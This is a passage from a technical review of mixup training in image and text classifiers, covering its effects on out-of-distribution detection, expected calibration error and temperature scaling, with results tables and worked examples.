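The largest independent test is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). The researchers took 56 versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. They tested each version with 21 detectors on eight out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, from unfamiliar animals to handwritten digits and artificial images, and averaged the results.

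| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Mean FPR95 (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.2 | 42.1 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 52.9 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 58.9 |

Mixup worsened detection here too. RegMixup did better than mixup but slightly worse than ERM, so its advantage over ERM in the CIFAR experiments did not carry over to this broader test. CutMix, which had outperformed ERM and mixup in its own paper, was the most accurate of the four networks but the worst at detection.

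Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation such as mixup narrows the range of the highest logits, so that those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The overlap would not change if both groups' logits shrank in proportion. Suppose the top logit is Gaussian in both groups, with an average of 10 on familiar images, 5 on unfamiliar ones, and a standard deviation of 3 in each. The AUROC is then 88%, and halving every logit does not change it. But if the averages fall to 5 and 3 and the standard deviation to 1.5, the AUROC drops to 83%, because the average has fallen by 50% for familiar images and only 40% for unfamiliar ones.

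The choice of detector matters a great deal. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) compared several detectors on networks trained with and without mixup. Mixup changed their AUROC as follows:

- Confidence lost 3.6 points.
- The energy score, which depends on the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes, lost 15.3 points.
- ODIN, which applies a temperature and a small change to the input before reading off the confidence, lost 21.0 points.
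- KNN, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest training images, gained 2.5 points.

The paper's own detector gained 6.4 points, which its authors attribute to a design that suits mixup's straight-line blends.

The energy result also helps interpret the figures reported by Pinto and colleagues. They avoided the Dempster–Shafer score for mixup because it gave worse results, and that score ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score. If they had used one score for all methods, mixup would have looked even worse.

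Detectors that use only the network's output also struggle to tell OOD images from ordinary images that the network misclassifies. Across all 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified ordinary images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. KNN was much less affected, at 89.1% and 84.0%. They recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for heavily regularised networks. Their main study covers a single architecture, though a smaller test on vision transformers gave consistent results.

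A variant of mixup can also help when it works on features instead of pixels. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used the pretrained model DINOv2 with KNN as the detector. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its variant raised the AUROC slightly, from 92.7% to 93.7%. Without the method's regularisation term, which ordinary mixup doesn't have, the AUROC was 91.7%, lower than with no mixing.

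In practice, a classifier has to reject both OOD inputs and its own mistakes on familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using a separate score and threshold for each, and accepting a prediction only if it passes both. They list mixup and RegMixup among the methods that improve OOD detection, but most of the tests above contradict this for ordinary mixup.

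Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two goals with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. CutMix made the network slightly more accurate and better at rejecting handwritten digits, but worse at detecting its own errors on ordinary test images. When they scored both tasks together, the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy did better.

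## Calibration on ordinary test data

Each ordinary test image belongs to one of the network's classes, so one can compare the network's confidence directly with its accuracy. Mixup usually improves calibration if the mixing strength α is small and the network would otherwise be overconfident. It worsens calibration if α is large or the network has little overconfidence to remove.

### ECE at different mixing strengths

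Thulasidasan and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with hard labels, with label smoothing, and with two strengths of mixup.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.12 | 0.023 | 78.28 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16 | 0.019 | 79.57 | 0.035 |
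| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04 | 0.100 | 79.54 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51 | 0.089 | 79.08 | 0.066 |

The two mixup networks are almost equally accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the expected calibration error (ECE) is five times as high with α = 1 as with α = 0.4. Choosing α by accuracy alone could therefore easily produce the worse-calibrated network. In further tests with several values of α, the ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4.

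The ECE falls and then rises because it counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. To separate them, Thulasidasan and colleagues defined the overconfidence error, which ignores every bin where accuracy exceeds confidence:

OE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · conf(B_m) · max(conf(B_m) − acc(B_m), 0)

Suppose a network is right on 95% of images and all its predictions fall in one bin. If its average confidence is 0.98, the ECE is 0.03 and the overconfidence error is 0.029. If heavier mixing lowers the confidence to 0.95, both errors are zero. If it lowers the confidence to 0.85, the overconfidence error stays at zero but the ECE rises to 0.10.

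A larger α lowers confidence further because it makes the labels softer. For two images of different classes, the average entropy of the mixed label is 0.23 with α = 0.2, 0.35 with α = 0.4 and 0.50 with α = 1, and it approaches log 2, or 0.69, as α grows. In the experiments, the overconfidence error fell steadily as α increased, but the ECE began to rise once underconfidence outweighed the remaining overconfidence.

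The gains at small α are modest. On CIFAR-10, the ECE improved by only 0.004, and with 10,000 test images the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002. On CIFAR-100, another table in the same paper gives an ECE of 0.047 instead of 0.035 for what appears to be the same mixup network, with the same accuracy of 79.57%. The higher figure would be almost no improvement over the 0.049 obtained with hard labels. Ferianc and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, found that mixup raised the ECE on CIFAR-10.

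Mixup's calibration benefit persisted when Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 epochs on both datasets. With hard labels, the training loss went to zero early on, whereas with mixup it stayed well above zero and the ECE showed no upward trend. They also tried manifold mixup, which averages the activations of hidden layers. An 18-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 0.22 after 200 epochs and 0.06 after 2,000, which was still no better than ordinary mixup after 200.

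### ImageNet and text

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet. Mixup and label smoothing both gave a lower ECE and overconfidence error than hard labels. Mixup was better calibrated than label smoothing on ResNeXt-101 but not on ResNet-50. Mixup was also about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods.

For text, they used a small convolutional network and mixed the word vectors. The three tasks were judging short movie reviews (MR), sorting questions by type (TREC) and judging longer film reviews (IMDB). Mixup reduced both the ECE and the overconfidence error on all three. They left out the strongest language models of the time because they wanted to measure the effect on calibration rather than achieve record accuracy.

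### Many parameters and few examples

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, found a simple model in which one can calculate how overconfident a classifier is and how much mixup helps. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 for lorries and y = −1 for cats. Each input is a list of p numbers from a Gaussian centred on yθ*, with variance 1 in every direction, so the two classes are mirror images of each other. The true logit gap in favour of "lorry" is 2θ*·x. Nobody knows θ*, so the classifier estimates it from n training examples by flipping the sign of every cat and taking the average:

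θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

It then uses 2θ̂·x as its logit gap. This would be perfectly calibrated if θ̂ equalled θ*. But each of the p numbers in θ̂ has an estimation error with variance 1/n, so the squared length of θ̂ is about ‖θ*‖² + p/n. The errors make the vector longer without pointing it towards the lorries. Among inputs to which the classifier gives a gap of 2v, the gap that matches the true frequencies is only 2rv, where

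r = ‖θ*‖² / (‖θ*‖² + p/n)

If θ* has length 1 and there are as many parameters as examples, r is 1/2, and every logit gap is twice as large as it should be.

Mixup replaces each product y_i x_i in the average with the product of a mixed label and a mixed input:

(λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j)(λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j)

Averaged over all pairs, the product of the mixed input and the mixed label is (λ² + (1 − λ)²)θ̂ plus a term close to zero, because the labels −1 and 1 almost cancel. With λ drawn from Beta(α, α), the average of λ² + (1 − λ)² is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 0.86 for α = 0.2 and 0.67 for α = 1. Mixup therefore shrinks θ̂ and all the logit gaps by the same factor.

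The next table shows what happens to predictions that have a confidence of 0.95 without mixup, if θ* has length 1.

| Parameters per example, p/n | Share of these predictions that are right | Confidence without mixup | Confidence with mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

With 100 examples per parameter, the original classifier is already well calibrated and mixup makes it underconfident. With two examples per parameter, mixup with α = 1 happens to calibrate it exactly. With fewer examples, mixup reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it. The shrinkage factor never drops below 1/2, even with infinite α.

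Zhang and colleagues prove both halves of this pattern for large n and p. If p/n lies in a certain constant range and θ* is not too long, some choice of mixing distribution lowers the ECE with high probability, but if p/n tends to zero, any fixed choice raises it. They also prove that, when θ* is long enough, a small amount of mixing, starting from none, lowers the ECE more when p/n is larger. Similar results hold for the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level. Mixing still improves calibration when the test data shift, provided the shift does not move the class centres much further apart. Shifts that bring the classes closer together always meet this condition, and they make the original classifier more overconfident.

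Experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit the theory. With α = 1, mixup reduced the ECE of wide or deep networks and sometimes increased it for small ones.

However, the model's classifier takes an average instead of minimising a loss, so the model leaves out the growth of logits during training. Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup changes nothing in linear regression, which does minimise a loss. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorems to inputs that a nonlinear function produces from Gaussian data, which covers many image generators. But they assume that the classifier has already learned to undo that function, so mixup has no influence on the features in their analysis.

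The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how mixup affects calibration in real networks. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million parameters for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, yet mixup with α = 1 raised its ECE from 0.023 to 0.100. In the model, p/n matters only because it determines how overconfident the classifier is without mixup. Weight decay, random crops and mirrored images reduce a real network's overconfidence without changing the number of parameters.

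In this model, apart from the small extra term, mixup with α = 1 has the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.5. It divides every logit gap by 1.5 without changing the predicted classes. Temperature scaling would have the advantage of using held-out data to set the temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also study pseudo-labelling, in which a network labels extra images itself and then trains on them. This can improve or worsen calibration, depending on how much labelled data there is. Adding mixup in the last step lowers the ECE in both cases. Choosing which images to mix may also help. *CalibrateMix* (2025) adds a guided form of mixup to FixMatch, a method for training on partly labelled data. On ImageNet, the ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.085, with almost the same error rate.

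### Overlapping classes

Mixup can calibrate a classifier better than temperature scaling if some inputs could truly belong to either of two classes. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) study this case in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*.

Suppose there are 100 classes, and that cats and small dogs look exactly alike, so the right prediction for such a picture is 0.5 for each. Each training picture still has only one label. A network that fits every label gives a picture near a training cat a high logit for "cat" and equally low logits for the other 99 classes, so "dog" gets the same probability as "lorry". Raising the temperature takes probability from "cat" and spreads it evenly over the other 99 classes. The temperature with the lowest cross-entropy gives "cat" 0.5 and every other class, including "dog", about 0.005.

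Chidambaram and Ge measure this failure by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true class probabilities to the predicted ones. In the example it is 2.30, compared with 3.91 for a network that gives each class a probability of 0.01. They prove that the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, just as it does for random guessing, even if one chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The proof rests on these assumptions:

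- The network fits every training label, with a logit gap greater than the logarithm of the number of classes, and gives all the wrong classes similar logits.
- The logit of a training example's class hardly changes in a small neighbourhood around that example.
- The classes are about equally common, and a fixed share of them overlap with at least one and at most a few others.
- There are many more training examples than classes.

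In a ResNeXt-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest logit on the training images averaged 14.6 and the second highest 0.4. The gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit barely changed when Chidambaram and Ge moved the images in random directions by up to roughly the distance to the nearest training image from another class.

The result implies little about ECE, which depends only on the predicted class and the confidence assigned to it. In the example, the network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE on these pictures is zero. It divides the other half of the probability wrongly among the remaining classes. That error matters more to a doctor who wants to know which second diagnosis to consider than to one who only wants to know whether to trust the first.

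Mixing avoids the problem because blends of cats and dogs fall among the ambiguous pictures and carry both labels. Lines between pairs of points have no volume in two or more dimensions, so Chidambaram and Ge prove this for a version that mixes d + 1 nearby points in d dimensions. In a plane, for example, blends of three points can fill a triangle. If a network learns the average label at every blend, its divergence is below a fixed constant, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. The constant isn't zero, so the predictions are reasonable but not perfect. The proof also requires that the blends cover nearly all real inputs, that classes that don't overlap are far apart, and that the network doesn't become too certain where there are no blends. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions, so this version would have to mix 3,073 of them at once, which is impractical. Chidambaram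 and Ge only conjecture that mixing two is enough for neural networks.

The first test of the idea used artificial data, with two Gaussian classes, 300-dimensional inputs and 4,000 training examples. The class centres differ by 0.25, 0.05 or 0.01 in every coordinate, so the best possible accuracy is about 98%, 67% or 53% respectively. The table gives the ECE of a ResNeXt-50.

| Training method | Difference 0.25 | Difference 0.05 | Difference 0.01 |
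|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.405 | 0.469 |
| Mixup, two points | 0.116 | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Mixing five points | 0.198 | 0.055 | 0.102 |

When the classes hardly overlap, mixing hurts, and mixing more points hurts more. When they overlap heavily, the order reverses.

Chidambaram and Ge created overlap between classes of photographs by pairing up the classes and giving some images the label of the partner class. On CIFAR-10 without wrong labels, the ECE was 0.226 for ERM with temperature scaling and 0.071 for mixup. With half the labels flipped, the values were 0.554 and 0.176. Mixup had the higher ECE only on house numbers without wrong labels, at 0.092 compared with 0.070 for ERM.

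These experiments exaggerate the weakness of temperature scaling. A very high temperature gives all classes equal probability, which with two classes means a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69. A temperature that minimises the loss on held-out data should therefore never do much worse than that. Yet the reported cross-entropy after scaling is 3.73 and 4.30 for the two overlapping pairs of Gaussians. On CIFAR-100 without wrong labels it is 5.50, although equal probabilities would give log 100, or 4.61. In the image tests, scaling lowered the cross-entropy of the ERM networks by about 9% every time, which is what a temperature near 1.1 would do to very confident mistakes, so the search for the best temperature probably stopped too early.

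Chidambaram and Ge instead attribute the small effect of scaling to their training, which used no weight decay or additional augmentation and continued until the networks fit every label. This certainly made the networks more overconfident. Before scaling, their ERM network on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.232, ten times that of the ResNet tested by Thulasidasan and colleagues, so mixup had much more overconfidence to correct.

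### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Two recent papers compare hard labels, label smoothing and mixup as baselines for new methods. Xie and colleagues used α = 0.2 for mixup and ε = 0.05 for label smoothing and averaged three runs. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, took some of their numbers from a 2023 paper with the same set-up. The table gives the ECE without temperature scaling. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

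| Dataset and network | Xie: hard labels | Xie: smoothing | Xie: mixup | Luo: hard labels | Luo: smoothing | Luo: mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.069 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
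| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.024 |

Mixup had a lower ECE than hard labels in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, where one paper found that mixup nearly doubled the ECE and the other found that it halved it, so details of training can determine whether mixup helps. Luo and colleagues also report that mixup lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.091 to 0.071.

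Label smoothing did better than mixup in all four comparisons on CIFAR-100, where the networks were most overconfident. In the decomposition by Carratino and colleagues, mixup with α = 0.2 smooths labels with ε = 0.10, twice the value Xie and colleagues used for label smoothing. Yet mixup reduced overconfidence less than label smoothing did, as expected if the shrunken inputs and the noise undo much of the smoothing.

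Luo and colleagues suggest another reason why mixup can leave a network overconfident. If two blends look so similar that the network can't give them very different predictions, training with cross-entropy fits the sharper label more closely. Suppose the targets for "cat" are 0.9 and 0.6, and the two predictions can differ by at most 0.15. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions are about 0.84 and 0.69, which miss the sharper target by 0.06 and the softer one by 0.09. With squared error, both would be missed by the same amount. On CIFAR-100, changing the loss on mixed images to squared error reduced the ECE from 0.087 to 0.025. Luo and colleagues mainly blame mixup's unrealistic overlays, and replacing these with blends from an image generator also gave an ECE of 0.025, even with cross-entropy.

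Heavy mixing still leads to poor calibration in recent tests. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an 18-layer ResNet trained with mixup correctly classified 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140.

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base to answer multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the ECE of the two Llama models, computed from the probabilities they gave to the answer letters.

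| Model and questions | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.105 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| Llama3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.045 |

Mixup lowered the ECE in all six of these tests, but the drop was large only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school questions. That set has the fewest training questions (1,119), and the models were most overconfident on it. Mixup also lowered accuracy there, from 81.3% to 79.6% for Llama3-8B.

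Label smoothing looks much better on the two easier sets partly because of how the ECE sorts predictions into bins. Most answers to easy questions have a confidence near 1 and fall into the same one or two bins, where overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. With bins that hold equal numbers of answers, the calibration error of Llama3-8B on SciQ was nearly the same for all three methods, at 0.061 with hard labels, 0.056 with label smoothing and 0.058 with mixup.

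When Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on other question sets, mixup improved calibration only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, mixup lowered the ECE from 0.254 to 0.238.

Researchers also use mixup to train models that write free text. *SFTMix* (2024) splits the training examples by whether a model is confident on them, then mixes examples from one group with examples from the other. This improved scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval-2, two tests of how well a model follows instructions. Those scores measure the quality of the answers, so they don't show whether calibration improved.

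## Underconfidence after mixup and its repairs

Some researchers conclude from underconfident networks that mixup is a poor calibration method altogether. Part of their evidence comes from networks that had little overconfidence to begin with, and the rest comes from comparisons that apply temperature scaling to every network, with or without mixup.

### Networks with little to correct

Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained several residual and densely connected networks on five image datasets. For Birds (200 species) and Cars (196 models), they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over all networks.

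| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, mixup (%) | ECE, ordinary training (%) | ECE, mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 96.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Birds | 78.5 | 79.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| Cars | 86.7 | 86.7 | 2.1 | 18.1 |

Mixup raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on four of the five datasets. The exception was CIFAR-100, the only dataset on which ordinary training left a large calibration error.

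On Cars, at least 4.8 points of the mixup networks' 18.1% ECE come from underconfidence. If a share a of the predictions in a bin is right, their average confidence can exceed a by at most 1 − a, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, which was 13.3%. The ECE also exceeds the error rate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so some of it is underconfidence there too.

Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup makes confidence change smoothly from one image to another but doesn't account for how many images of each class lie in between, which is what calibration depends on. They suggest that Thulasidasan and colleagues saw better results because they used shallower networks. Depth is an unlikely reason, since deeper networks tend to be more overconfident and would give mixup more to correct. The larger α that Maroñas and colleagues used is a more plausible reason, at least on CIFAR,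 where they took their settings from the original mixup paper, which used α = 1. They were also surprised that mixup hurt pretrained networks, but those networks tend to be well calibrated, and a well-calibrated network has no overconfidence for mixup to remove.

Deep ensembles can also cause underconfidence. The confidence of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average confidence of the members. With two classes, if one network gives "cat" 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.7, the ensemble gives "cat" 0.6, although the members' average confidence is 0.8. Ensembles are also usually more accurate than their members, so averaging corrects overconfident networks but makes underconfident networks more underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found that mixup and ensembling together gave worse calibration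 than either alone. Wang and colleagues cite this result and the explanation that both methods lower confidence.

### Before and after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes so little compute that anyone who cares about calibration can apply it. Wang and colleagues therefore compared mixup with ERM both before and after scaling. They used ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, with three values of α and three runs of each set-up.

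Before temperature scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had the higher ECE in 39, the lower in seven and the same in two. Six of the seven where it was lower were on CIFAR-100, mostly with α = 0.1. The results were much the same when the best temperature was chosen on the test set itself, so a badly chosen temperature doesn't explain them. The table gives the ECE of the 110-layer network in percent.

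| Dataset | ERM, before | ERM, after | Mixup α = 0.1, before | Mixup α = 0.1, after | Mixup α = 1, before | Mixup α = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 13.8 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 1.08 | 10.5 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9 | 2.64 | 6.0 | 1.37 | 7.5 | 3.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.7 | 1.36 | 9.8 | 1.55 | 5.0 | 2.26 |

On Tiny ImageNet, mixup with α = 1 had a quarter of ERM's ECE before scaling and 1.7 times as much after it.

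Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of models by ECE because a single temperature corrects only errors that all predictions share. If confidence is too low on easy images and too high on hard ones, any temperature that helps one group harms the other. The ECE before scaling includes both kinds of error.

For example, suppose two networks each sort images into two classes. Half the test images are easy, and both networks get 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and both get 70% right.

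| | Share right | Confidence of network A | Network A, logits divided by 3 | Confidence of network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 95% | 99.99% | 95% | 88% |
| Hard images | 70% | 92.7% | 70% | 78% |
| ECE | | 13.8% | 0% | 7.5% |

Network B looks better at first, but no temperature brings its ECE below about 7.5%. Network A was far too confident, yet its logits still reflected how much harder the second group was. Network B has lost much of that contrast. The test-time correction by Carratino and colleagues also multiplies all logits by one number, so it can't restore the contrast either.

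Mixup's harm to the ECE after scaling is small in absolute terms. Averaged over the networks, mixup with α = 1 raised it by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.4 on SVHN and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet. Even a perfectly calibrated network has a positive ECE by chance, about 1.2% on average for 10,000 test images if its confidences are spread evenly over 15 bins. After scaling, the ERM networks on Tiny ImageNet scored between 1.2% and 1.4%, close to that level. The mixup networks with α = 1 scored between 1.5% and 2.3%, so they were probably still somewhat miscalibrated.

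Other groups have only partly reproduced the reversal. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, found that a ResNet-101 trained with mixup had a higher ECE after scaling than one trained with ERM on all three datasets tested. In the results that Luo and colleagues compiled, mixup was worse after scaling in three of six comparisons, including both on CIFAR-10, and better in the other three. The evidence against mixup is therefore strongest on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and inconsistent on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

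All of these comparisons use test images from the same source as the images used to fit the temperature. Under covariate shift, low confidence can be an advantage. Bouniot and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.3% for mixup and 21.8% for ERM on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both without temperature scaling.

### The effect of softened labels

Wang and colleagues blame the shrinkage of the labels, which is the label smoothing part of Carratino and colleagues' decomposition. They tested this with their four reduced versions of mixup. The table shows how much each version changed the ECE after temperature scaling compared with ERM, in percentage points averaged over the networks. Negative numbers are improvements.

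| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Shrunken inputs and labels, no noise | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Original inputs, mixed labels | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Blends within one class, hard labels | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Blends of any images, hard labels | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |

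Softening the labels without mixing the images did more harm than mixup on every dataset, so the mixed images seem to offset some of the damage, as the decomposition suggests. The damage fits the analysis by Xia and colleagues, because lowering the top logit most where the prediction is most likely to be right reduces the contrast between easy and hard images, as in network B.

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, trained networks with hard labels and with label smoothing, which also softens the labels. They applied temperature scaling to both and measured the cross-entropy on test data. Label smoothing gave a higher (worse) cross-entropy in all five image settings, including 0.219 against 0.186 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. But on 20 Newsgroups, where a small network sorts messages by topic, label smoothing remained much better after scaling, at 0.636 against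 0.731. Softened labels therefore don't always make the scaled network worse. Cross-entropy also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

### Recovering the outputs for the original images

Blends with hard labels calibrated well after scaling but gave up mixup's gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep both. Their method assumes that a network trained with mixup is roughly linear between two images, so that the logits for a blend are the same blend of the logits for the originals. If one mixes images a and b twice, with weights λ_1 and λ_2, and the network returns the logits g_1 and g_2, one can solve two equations for the originals:

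f(a) = [(1 − λ_2) g_1 − (1 − λ_1) g_2] / (λ_1 − λ_2)

f(b) = [λ_1 g_2 − λ_2 g_1] / (λ_1 − λ_2)

Suppose the logit for "cat" is 4 on a blend that is 80% cat photo and 1 on a blend that is 20% cat photo. The recovered logit is (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1)/0.6 = 5 for the cat photo and 0 for the other image. The closer the two weights are, the more dividing by their difference magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the first blend's logit becomes an error of about 0.13 in the cat photo's recovered logit with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but 0.3 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

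Wang and colleagues first used these equations at test time, mixing each test image with 15 random partners and averaging the recovered outputs. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE after scaling from 3.02% to 1.39%. The averaging also made each prediction much slower, and ordinary ensembles did about as well for the same amount of computation.

They then used the equations during training. The program mixes each pair twice, recovers the logits for the two originals and compares these with the original hard labels. The best version does this in every block of the network as well as at the output, and always keeps λ_1 and λ_2 more than 1/2 apart. After scaling, its average ECE was 0.04 to 0.53 points lower than ERM's on all four datasets. It was also 0.4 to 3.4 points more accurate than ERM, whereas ordinary mixup with α = 1 lost accuracy on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

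Training on hard labels again pushes logit gaps towards infinity, so this repair relies on temperature scaling to correct the overconfidence. Tests by Bouniot and colleagues show how much worse calibration is without that step. They trained a ResNet-101 with several methods and averaged the results over four runs. The table gives the ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after |
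|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.30 | 0.58 | 14.33 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 | 1.47 | 5.77 | 2.58 | 5.49 | 1.93 |
| Repair by Wang and colleagues | 2.30 | 0.93 | 9.55 | 2.39 | 7.86 | 1.52 |
| Distance-dependent mixup | 2.20 | 0.47 | 2.23 | 1.11 | 3.04 | 1.06 |

Without scaling, the repair by Wang and colleagues had a higher ECE than mixup on all three datasets. With scaling, it beat mixup on all three but beat ERM only on Tiny ImageNet.

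### Mixing by distance

The last row of the table is Bouniot and colleagues' own method, which mixes similar images heavily and dissimilar ones lightly. Using Liu and colleagues' definition of a wrong mixed label, they prove that the probability of such a label is at least

min(λ, 1 − λ) · W / R

where W is the distance between the two classes and R is the largest distance between any two inputs. An even blend of two very different classes is the worst case. Like the idea of manifold intrusion, this depends on what one takes the true class of an overlay to be.

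Two experiments support the idea. In the first, a ResNet-18 trained without mixup classified 10,000 blends of test images. The further apart the two original images were, the less often the network gave the blend the class of either one. In the second, a ResNet-34 had a lower ECE when trained on blends of the closer half of the pairs in each batch than on blends of the more distant half. Mixing too small a share of the pairs reduced accuracy, however, so the researchers preferred to keep every pair and vary the mixing weight.

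In their method, the mixing weight for each pair comes from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution with

τ = τ_max · exp(−(d − 1) / (2τ_std²))

d is the squared distance between the two images' features inside the network, divided by the batch average. With the usual settings, τ_max = 1 and τ_std = 0.25, a pair at the average squared distance gets τ = 1. If the squared distance is 20% below average, τ is 5 and most blends are fairly even. If it is 20% above average, τ is 0.2 and most blends are close to one of the originals.

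After temperature scaling, this method had a lower ECE than both ERM and mixup on all three datasets, although RegMixup did better on Tiny ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ECE without scaling was 6.9%, about half of mixup's.

Bouniot and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer wrong labels, but weaker label smoothing may matter too. Images with similar features often belong to the same class, and mixing two images of the same class leaves the label hard, whatever the proportions. Pairs from different classes tend to be further apart and so get a small τ. The method therefore smooths labels less than ordinary mixup with α = 1, and Wang and colleagues would expect the weaker smoothing to help after scaling.

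*CalibrateMix*, the guided form of mixup for partly labelled data, instead mixes dissimilar images. During training, it tracks how far the logit of each image's class exceeds the others and treats images with a small margin as hard. It then mixes easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, choosing each partner from the least similar 5%.

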